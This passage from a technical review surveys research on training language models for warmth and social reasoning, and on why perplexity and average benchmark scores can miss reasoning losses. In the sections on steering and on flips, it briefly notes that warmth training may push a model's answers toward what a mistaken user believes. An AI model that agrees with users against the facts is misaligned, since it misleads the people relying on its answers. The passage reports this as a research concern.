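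Liu and colleagues also trained the model against an opponent that moved at random, and training collapsed. Against a fixed Gemini or Mistral model, performance improved at first and then levelled off. The win rate against the Gemini opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, which they interpret as the model learning to exploit one player's weaknesses. Exploiting particular weaknesses is less useful against an opponent that keeps adapting.

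Poker alone took the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to 43.4%, or 9.4 of the 10.5 points it gained from all three games. Poker is social in the sense that a player has to guess what someone else knows, but it requires no persuasion and no conversation. It does require calculation. A player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet can't win by calling:

$$EV(\text{call}) = 0 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = -2 \qquad EV(\text{fold}) = -1$$

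Folding is better because it has the higher expected value (EV) in chips. The model learned to set out such cases one by one, as it might in a mathematics problem.

To test whether this habit carried over, the team used GPT-4.1 to label patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. The model therefore used similar methods in both settings, but it may not have learned them from the games, since a base model has already seen a great deal of mathematics.

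### Dialogue inside a single model

A model can also practise dialogue without a partner, by writing all the parts itself. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for this in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems. A judge model counted four behaviours:

- asking a question and then answering it;
- switching to another viewpoint or approach;
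- setting conflicting views against each other;
- reconciling those views.

After adjustment for length, repeated question-answering appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 34.5 percentage points more often than in DeepSeek-V3's, a model built on the same base without the reasoning training. The difference was 21.3 points for switching viewpoints and 19.1 for reconciliation. QwQ-32B showed all four behaviours more often than its ordinary counterpart, by 29 to 46 points.

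Some of this behaviour is social only in a loose sense. A remark such as "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, but it could equally be one person checking their own work.

Kim and colleagues then tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. When they amplified an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. However, randomly chosen conversational features beat randomly chosen non-conversational ones by only 4.2 points, so most of the improvement seems specific to the surprise feature.

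The controlled training experiment is more informative. A larger model wrote correct solutions to the same Countdown problems in two forms, as dialogues between two to four characters and as monologues by a single voice. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on about 500 examples of either dialogues or monologues, then applied RL with a reward for correct answers and the required format. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

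| Model | RL steps | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40 | 18 |

For Qwen, the clearest benefit was speed, since a third copy trained with RL alone eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one. For Llama, the gap between the dialogue-trained and monologue-trained models widened, and the monologue-trained model levelled off at around 18% accuracy, so final accuracy appears to have differed as well. Qwen models tuned on Countdown dialogues also learned to identify false political headlines faster than models without that tuning.

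The dialogues and monologues differed in more than the number of voices. In the paper's example dialogue, the characters calculate 5 × 4 = 20, notice that the target is 32 and start again. The example monologue reaches the right answer on the first attempt and checks it once. The dialogues may therefore have taught the model to recover from mistakes. Monologues with the same mistakes and corrections would test this, but Kim and colleagues did not include any.

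According to *Position* (2026), which argues that models should learn to reason through conversation, *Collaborative Reasoner* (Ni and colleagues, 2025) trained models on conversations in which partners had to resolve disagreements and persuade each other. The reported improvement was up to 29% over solitary step-by-step reasoning. This comparison can't isolate the value of disagreement. That would require training a second model on equally long conversations about the same problems in which the partners agree from the start.

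### Which ingredient matters?

The improvements could come from social content, from strategic planning, from learning to check one's own work, or simply from RL.

The gains in reasoning probably don't come from RL alone. Training against random opponents did not improve reasoning in the SPIRAL experiments, and rewarding empathy by RL left mathematics scores almost unchanged. Social content doesn't seem necessary for the gains, since two earlier projects improved mathematics without an opponent. Liu and colleagues cite ViGaL, which used RL on single-player visual games. Lu and colleagues describe Logic-RL, in which training on logic puzzles improved results in a mathematics competition.

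Planning and self-checking are therefore the better candidates, although social interaction could still add something to them. A poker experiment that none of these teams ran could test this. One model would play against a copy of itself, as in SPIRAL. Another would play with the same cards and stakes against a machine that bets at stated odds, which would be adjusted during training to keep the games close. Both models would need to compare cases and calculate expected values, but only the first would face a player with a strategy of its own. If both improved equally at mathematics, planning would be enough to explain the gain.

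### Practice at inferring beliefs

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look requires tracking her false belief that the marble is still in the basket. Harder versions nest several beliefs, as in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

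Lu and colleagues used RL to train five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions with up to three levels of belief. The models did well even on new questions with four levels. The smallest improved from 23.8% to 85.8%.

The smaller models improved while reasoning less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM, a standard test of nested beliefs, rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. In one example, the smallest model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave the right answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on bare answers was just as effective, and the standard 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.0% on four-level questions after SFT, compared with 82.8% after reinforcement learning (RL). Scripts had generated many of the stories from templates, so the models could probably use regularities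 in the stories instead of following each character's beliefs.

The larger models kept writing out their reasoning, and it contained information that another model could use. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on four-level questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% when Lu and colleagues gave it the reasoning of one 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy was still 77.3% when they removed the final sentence of the reasoning, which often contained the answer.

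Even so, none of the five models improved at arithmetic. Their GSM8K scores fell by 0.3 to 2.8 points after RL. The larger models had little room to improve, since they started above 91%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 70.3% and fell to 67.5%. Lu and colleagues treat these changes as neither a gain nor a loss, which is reasonable because the changes are small. After SFT, scores dropped close to zero. The models had learned to reply with a word or phrase, so the drop may reflect a change in answer format rather than a loss of ability.

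The contrast with self-play suggests that transfer depends on whether shortcuts keep working during training. If a shortcut works on a fixed set of templates, the model can stop reasoning without losing reward. An opponent that learns can make the same shortcut fail. This could explain why training on poker helped with mathematics and training on questions about beliefs did not, but it is an inference from experiments that also differed in their models and tasks.

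### Does reasoning training improve social inference?

The reverse question is whether models trained to reason are better at inferring what people think. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three tests. HiToM covers nested beliefs, ToMATO uses questions about characters in conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with reasoning for three pairs of models.

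| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The DeepSeek pair is the most relevant to training, because only R1 had been trained by RL to reason at length. Each Qwen pair compares the same weights with written reasoning off and on, so it measures the effect of reasoning at test time.

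Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on difficult questions. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest. But they limited most answers to 2,048 tokens, so many of the failures could be unfinished answers. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would take effect. When the team made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning.

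The limit explains less on ToMATO, where Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% with its reasoning capped at 1,000 tokens, still below the 73.2% it scored without reasoning.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. The researchers wrote 14 variations on simple tests, with small changes meant to trip up a model that relies on familiar patterns. Claude earned 10 out of 14 points with reasoning switched on and 7 with it off. De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes existing abilities more reliable rather than creating new ones. However, their tests are very small, and they could not compare Claude with its base model.

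Some results from earlier work show that reasoning can both help and harm the same skill. On a reworded version of a standard test, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 64.0%, 64.5% and 64.0% at low, medium and high effort. Between low and high effort, however, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. The model became much better at recognising when a character was mistaken, but it also treated characters as mistaken when they were right. By contrast, o1 became more accurate on true beliefs as its effort increased.

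Transfer can therefore be one-way, as measures of task affinity suggest. DeepSeek-R1's training was associated with a higher score on ToMBench, but training on theory-of-mind questions did not raise GSM8K scores. Self-play in games raised mathematics scores, but reasoning training did not reliably improve the inference of beliefs in conversations. These comparisons involve different models and social tasks, so they can't show which direction is stronger in general. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on a social game and another on mathematics, with the same algorithm and amount of computation, and then give both the same tests of mathematics and social inference.

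## Why can perplexity stay almost level while reasoning gets worse?

The experiments on warmth, empathy and games judged models by their answers. A cheaper check after fine-tuning is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the exponential of the model's average loss per token. For a text of N tokens, that gives

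$$PPL = e^{(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_N)/N} \qquad\qquad \ell_i = -\log p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability the model gave token i after seeing the tokens before it. Log-perplexity is therefore the same quantity as the usual training loss. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

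*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that researchers like perplexity because it needs only text, with no one to mark the answers, and because it changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so it can serve as a training loss. But it depends heavily on the test text, and tends to be lower the more that text resembles the training data.

Perplexity is good at detecting broad damage. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports perplexity on Wikipedia text for models tuned on a relational reasoning task. The models lost their general language ability entirely when all their weights were trained, but largely kept it when trained with LoRA. A developer who sees perplexity jump after warmth training has good reason to stop and investigate.

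### One wrong turn in 200 tokens

Suppose a reference solution has 200 tokens and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.111. Fine-tuning then lowers the probability of one decisive token, such as a plus sign where a minus sign would be wrong, from 0.9 to 0.1:

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{199 \log 0.9 + \log 0.1}{200}\right) \approx 1.123$$

Perplexity has risen by only 1.1%, yet the model now chooses the wrong step nine times out of ten. If the other 199 tokens affect only the wording, and the model never corrects the mistake, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. Lowering all 200 probabilities from 0.9 to 0.89 would give almost the same perplexity, 1.124, but accuracy would fall only to 89%.

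Small drops in accuracy at several steps can do similar harm. If a solution has 20 decisive tokens and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves the problem 82% of the time. At 98% per token, it solves the problem 67% of the time. Averaged over 200 tokens, the same drop in per-token accuracy raises perplexity by about 0.1%.

Real solutions do contain decisive tokens. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models with up to 8 billion parameters solve mathematics problems, then finish their own solutions 64 times from successive points. They call a token a cliff if the estimated chance of a right answer drops sharply after it. In one solution, a model factoring 1,092 into primes wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there ended in a wrong answer.

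To test whether such tokens cause failure, Ko and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to school-level problems and restarted them with and without the first cliff token. New attempts that began just before the token were right 60% of the time, compared with 23% for attempts that kept it.

Mathematical text also tends to have low perplexity. Wu, Vu and colleagues (2024) found in *MIXTURE-OF-SKILLS* that various language models gave it lower perplexity than ordinary prose, even though mathematics is hard for them. This is probably because much of a worked solution repeats symbols from the line above. In the average, these easy tokens outweigh the few where the model has to make a choice.

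### When perplexity rises and reasoning does not suffer

A change of style can raise perplexity without making reasoning worse. Suppose warmth training leaves the probability of the decisive token at 0.9 but lowers the probability of 20 tokens of dry phrasing from 0.9 to 0.3. Perplexity on the reference solution rises to 1.240, an increase about ten times as large as the one caused by the wrong turn, but the model solves the problem as often as before.

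Perplexity is sensitive to style even when the writing is good. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives examples in which a 13-billion-parameter model scored texts written by other models. Repetitive text and very simple text had the lowest perplexity, and a well-formed sentence with an unusual use of the word "carrot" had the highest.

Rising loss can even accompany better reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on long worked solutions for a fixed number of updates. The model averaged 17% accuracy on three hard reasoning tests after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 examples. The loss on held-out solutions rose substantially as the number of passes grew.

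Part of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers. They completed 24% of their solutions after one pass and about 89% after 32. The token that ends a solution can be one among thousands, so learning when to write it hardly changes the average loss. But in a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% after 128, so a developer can't just ignore a rising loss.

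*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes another reason multiple-choice scores can move differently from perplexity. Accuracy depends on whether the right option has a lower loss than the wrong ones, not on how high the losses are. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.5 on the right option and from 2.2 to 3.2 on a wrong one, the model has become worse at predicting both, but it distinguishes them better because the gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.7.

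### Continuing from its own steps

Developers usually compute perplexity on text that the model didn't write. The model predicts each token from the reference solution up to that point, even if it would have written something different. In the worked example, the model's low probability on the decisive token raises perplexity, but the model then predicts the rest of the solution with the correct token in place. When the model works alone, it has to continue from whatever it wrote.

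The two quantities average over different solutions:

$$L_{ref} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim ref}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y|x)\right] \qquad\qquad J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here x is the problem, y is a solution of |y| tokens, and R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. L_ref averages over reference solutions, while J, the model's accuracy, averages over solutions the model writes itself. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of mismatch between training and use as one reason it is hard to forecast how well a model will solve problems.

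A model working alone can also recover from its mistakes. In the cliff-token experiments, 32.4% of the solutions with at least one cliff still ended in the right answer. In one of them, the estimated chance of success dropped to 16%, then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Polished reference solutions contain few mistakes to correct, so perplexity on them barely measures this skill. Social training could weaken or strengthen it without changing perplexity much.

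### What the proof by Veličković and colleagues establishes

The most formal criticism of perplexity comes from Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They study a simple task in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it. Their proof has four steps:

1. Take a string α that can grow without limit, and assume that the model copies it correctly at every length, giving each bit a probability of at least 1 − γ.
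2. Flip one bit to make a new string, β. In a long enough string, one bit is such a small share of the input that the model's output probabilities barely change. This follows from an earlier theorem about Transformers, the type of network behind most language models.
3. The model therefore still writes α when it should write β, and gets the flipped bit wrong.
4. The loss on that bit may be large, but it is finite, and averaging over N bits divides it by N.

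As N grows, the log-perplexity of the failed copy falls to −log(1 − γ) or less, up to an arbitrarily small margin. For a model that is almost certain of every bit, this bound is close to zero. If 999 bits have a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit has 0.001, the perplexity is 1.008, compared with 1.001 for a correct copy. The proof lets the model continue from its own output, so averaging hides the error even when the model isn't given any steps.

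Veličković and colleagues checked this with a small Transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, using a string of 0s and the same string with a final 1. As the strings grew longer, the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

The theorem assumes that the model is a decoder-only Transformer with a common type of position encoding, and that it always picks the most probable token. Extending it to random sampling requires errors to be unlikely over the whole string. The hardest assumption to meet is that the model copies confidently at any length, which is difficult for current models.

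Even when the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees only that some failure of this kind exists. It doesn't establish how common such failures are or whether they occur on the kinds of questions users ask. It also concerns a single fixed model, whereas studying the effect of fine-tuning requires comparing two versions. A developer therefore can't use it to estimate how often warmth training reduces reasoning accuracy without a visible rise in perplexity.

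### Confidence without accuracy

A second argument from the same work needs no long strings. Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its log-perplexity is

$$L = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

Three hypothetical models show how this can mislead:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence c | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.6 | 1.74 |
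| B | 80% | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| C | 91% | 0.999 | 1.86 |

A developer who chose the model with the lowest perplexity would pick B, the least accurate. Model A has higher perplexity because it gives too little probability to its answers, most of which are right. Model C does because it gives nearly all the probability to a wrong answer in the 9% of cases it gets wrong.

Setting the perplexities of an old and a new model equal gives the accuracy a′ that the new one needs at confidence c′:

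$$a' = \frac{L + \log(1-c')}{\log(1-c') - \log c'}$$

If model A's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, perplexity stays the same when accuracy falls from 90% to a′ = 76%, so perplexity would improve even if accuracy fell to 77%. Veličković and colleagues plot these equal-perplexity curves for many starting points. They find large regions where selecting by perplexity would reject a more accurate model, and others where it would accept a less accurate one.

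A real model's confidence varies from one prediction to another, so the team also trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower perplexity were usually more accurate (the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

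This suggests being especially careful with perplexity when fine-tuning changes a model's confidence or when the test differs from the training data. Both can happen in post-training. For example, Qi and colleagues conclude that longer RL mainly makes a model more confident in answers it could already find.

### Evidence from altered models

The closest evidence on a social disposition comes from *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which changed models' behaviour without training them. Raj took the average difference between a model's activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that show its opposite, then added or subtracted this difference while the model was running. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters up and down on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and limited the strength of each intervention so that scores on three multiple-choice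 benchmarks would fall by at most 3 points.

Across the 56 conditions, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, while GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points. A developer who saw only that rise in perplexity would not have expected such a large loss in arithmetic. The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, however, and only 14 conditions individually showed a clear fall. The averages also cover all seven behaviours, so they don't isolate the effect of sycophancy.

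Studies of compressed models also find that perplexity changes less than accuracy. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its numbers with less precision, which saves memory and computation. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), the best settings raised perplexity by 6 to 16% and cut accuracy on factual questions by 10 to 23%. Perplexity still ranked the settings correctly by how much damage they did.

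Models with equal rises in perplexity can also lose different amounts of ability. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), heavy quantisation raised the perplexity of a Qwen and a Granite model by nearly the same amount, about 45%. The Granite model could still write rare words but had lost much of its ability to define them, while the Qwen model largely kept that ability. Both quantisation studies tested knowledge, so they show that perplexity can miss a selective loss, but they don't show that it misses a loss of reasoning.

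### Where perplexity does track ability

Across separately developed models, perplexity is a good guide to benchmark scores. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares these scores with bits per character, which is the loss in another unit. The correlations were −0.881 for HellaSwag (a common-sense test), −0.951 for TriviaQA and −0.890 for MMLU. Perplexity can also be a useful guide for reasoning. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to rank ways of writing out solutions for a 4-billion-parameter model, and the rank correlation with their effectiveness was 0.82.

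*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes several studies in which perplexity failed to predict how well models understood long texts. A variant called LongPPL restored the link by scoring only the tokens that depend on distant context. But it did worse than ordinary perplexity at ranking the ways of writing out solutions, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.62, so the right tokens to score vary with the task.

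Models that predict text better after pretraining do not always reason better after post-training. Qi and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 320 billion tokens. More text improved their scores on multiple-choice tests of next-token prediction, with diminishing gains. After SFT and RL, however, several scores on non-mathematical reasoning fell when pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens. These tests measured accuracy, not perplexity, so the evidence is indirect.

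These findings are compatible. A much better pretrained model usually predicts both ordinary and decisive tokens better, so perplexity, which averages over all tokens, reflects its ability. Fine-tuning for a particular manner can affect the two kinds of token differently, and the versions a developer compares may differ by only a few per cent in perplexity. A large rise in perplexity is therefore a useful warning, but a small rise is weak evidence that reasoning is intact.

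### Choosing a better target for gradients

Gradient methods inherit these faults when they use a reference loss. If g_ref is the gradient of the average loss on a worked solution, and g_s is the social gradient, then −ηg_s · g_ref predicts the change in log-perplexity after a small step. The inner product is itself an average over tokens:

$$g_s \cdot g_{ref} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} g_s \cdot g_t$$

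Suppose 199 tokens each have a loss gradient whose inner product with the social gradient is 0.01, and for the decisive token it is −1. The average is about +0.005, so an experimenter would report no conflict. A small social step would lower perplexity but raise the loss on the decisive token. A lookahead score based on the same reference loss would also fail to detect that increase.

Measuring loss only on the final answer does not solve the problem. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the parts of a network that seemed least important. Judging importance by the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by 27.6 and 32.2 points in two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The answer is often easy to predict from the full working, so the loss on it adds little information.

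The loss on decisive tokens measures reasoning more directly than perplexity does, but finding those tokens by repeated completion takes a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours for 230 problems and seven models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a faster method, a binary search for tokens that sharply change the chance of success, although it can miss some of them.

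Entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, is a substitute that takes less compute. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran RL for mathematics using gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher on two competition tests. Training on only the other 80% worked badly.

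High entropy doesn't guarantee that a token matters to the solution. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan the solution, while many reflect a choice of phrasing. Warmth training is meant to change phrasing, so a target based on entropy alone could count a change in tone as damage. Some decisive errors also occur at tokens with very low entropy, and these made up 48% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B.

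An RL gradient on correctness avoids having to label tokens at all. For the accuracy J defined above, it is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)]$$

A social step changes accuracy by about −ηg_s · ∇J, so a positive inner product now predicts harm. Accuracy is measured on the model's own solutions, and tone doesn't affect it as long as the answer is right. But estimating its gradient takes many samples and works best on problems that the model sometimes fails. If success depends on one choice with probability p = σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). That slope is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. The accuracy gradient can therefore be small even when longer training will damage a skill the model has mastered, and a developer would have to train the model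 and test it to find out.

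## What do average benchmark scores hide?

Once a developer has trained a warmer model, the direct way to look for damage is to test it. The result is usually one accuracy figure per benchmark, and often a single average over all of them. These figures can be too coarse in four ways:

- **Averaging over items:** new right answers cancel new wrong ones.
- **Averaging over tests:** gains on some benchmarks cancel a collapse on another.
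- **Multiple choice instead of written answers:** picking an option takes less than writing out a solution.
- **Questions without a social setting:** no user is sad or mistaken, so a warm model has nobody to comfort or agree with.

### Losses and gains on the same test

Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 problems. After fine-tuning, it fails 40 that it used to solve and solves 35 that it used to fail. Accuracy drops by only 1 point, from 80% to 79%, but 75 results have changed, or 15% of the test. A change between right and wrong, in either direction, is called a *flip*. If 60 of the 75 flips had been from right to wrong, accuracy would have dropped by 9 points.

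The 1-point drop could also be an accident of which problems the test contains. The standard error estimates how much a result typically varies from one sample of problems to another. When both models answer the same n problems, only the flips matter. With b losses and c gains, the standard error of the change is

$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.0001}{500}} \approx 0.017$$

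That is 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.4. An unpaired comparison uses only the two accuracies, as if they came from separate sets of problems. With an accuracy p of about 80%, its standard error is 2.5 points:

$$SE_{unpaired} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.32}{500}} \approx 0.025$$

A test has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level when the true harm is about 2.8 standard errors. The table shows the smallest harm, in percentage points, that tests of different sizes can detect this reliably, assuming a 15% flip rate and an accuracy of about 80%.

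| Problems | Paired comparison | Unpaired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 1,319 (all of GSM8K's test problems) | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

With 500 problems, even a paired test would detect a true 2-point loss only about one time in five.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so some flips are not caused by training. If there are 100 problems out of the 500 that the original model solves only half the time, its results on about 50 of those 100 will differ between two runs. Running the unchanged model twice shows how many flips to expect without training.

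### Why gains and losses cancel

The term "flips" comes from research on compressed models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with the originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, two of the compression methods flipped 12 to 30% of answers.

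It is odd that about as many answers become right as become wrong, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but on a question with four options only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence, which they measured as the gap in probability between its first and second choices. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the average gap on MMLU was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. A small disturbance is therefore more likely to change a wrong answer. One form of compression changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

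Suppose a model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. At those rates, it loses 30 of the right answers and changes 53 of the wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become correct, it gains about 18 right answers, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points even though about 48 answers switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that the share that became correct was usually higher than a third, which brings gains and losses closer together.

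This explanation fits cases where training changes answers in no particular direction. But warmth training may push answers towards whatever the user believes, so when the user is wrong, most of the answers that change could go from right to wrong.

Dutta and colleagues recommended reporting flips together with KL divergence, the measure of distance from the starting model that Shenfeld and colleagues used for forgetting. On MMLU, the two rose together across compressed models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (October 2026), Felicio tested a related link on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio counted how often the most probable next token changed, whether or not the change made an answer wrong.

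Total variation tracked these changes better than KL divergence did. For two sets of next-token probabilities p and q, it is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

where v runs over all possible tokens. An average total variation of 0.05 went with a change in about 5% of top tokens, on almost any text. The number of changes that went with a given KL divergence varied fourfold between models and texts.

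Two texts with the same average KL divergence can have different numbers of changed top tokens. For small disturbances, the chance that a top token changes grows with the square root of the divergence at that token. Suppose every token in a 100-token text has a divergence of 0.01. The average square root is 0.1. In a second text of the same length, four tokens have a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none. The average divergence is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.02, so the second text would have about a fifth as many changed tokens. Mathematical solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain.

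Neither KL divergence nor the share of changed top tokens shows whether a change harms a model. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. A developer can therefore use these measures to notice that a model has changed, but not to judge its reasoning. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models.

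### Flips at each stage of training

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to count flips in nearly 30 combinations of model and training. It also corrected for lucky guesses, because a model that guesses right before training and wrong afterwards hasn't forgotten anything.

They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Three-quarters of random guesses on a four-option question are wrong, so every three wrong answers imply one lucky right answer. With accuracy a before training and a′ after it, the expected share of lost answers that is due to chance is

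$$F_{chance} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards. The formula for gains gives the same number, so the correction lowers the counts of gains and losses equally and does not affect the net change.

If the 500 problems in the earlier example had four options each, the formula would give 0.2 × 0.21 / 3 = 1.4%, or 7 problems. The corrected counts would be 33 losses and 28 gains. If accuracy were 50% before and after training, the correction would rise to 8.3% of the test. The formula may overcorrect, because it treats guesses before and after training as independent, and a model that repeats the same guess produces no flip.

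These are some of the corrected totals, in per cent:

| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
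| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. Llama appeared to make a small overall gain of 0.6 points, but its results differed greatly by subject. In mathematics, it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. On questions about sports and film recommendations, it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%.

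Harmon and colleagues describe most of the losses as low to moderate, and smaller than earlier research on forgetting would suggest. They also warn that a model may still know an answer it no longer gets right. Raw models saw worked examples in the prompt and tuned models did not, so the change of prompt may explain some of the changed answers. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, where the scorer could miss them. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, and the correction for guessing doesn't fully remove its effect.

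The training runs in the last three rows are the most similar to warmth training because they start from a finished assistant. The OpenThinker3 and Nemotron models have the same number of parameters, but one gained slightly on balance and the other lost 11 points. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained such differences, though training on a mix of subjects seemed to help.

### Turnover during RL

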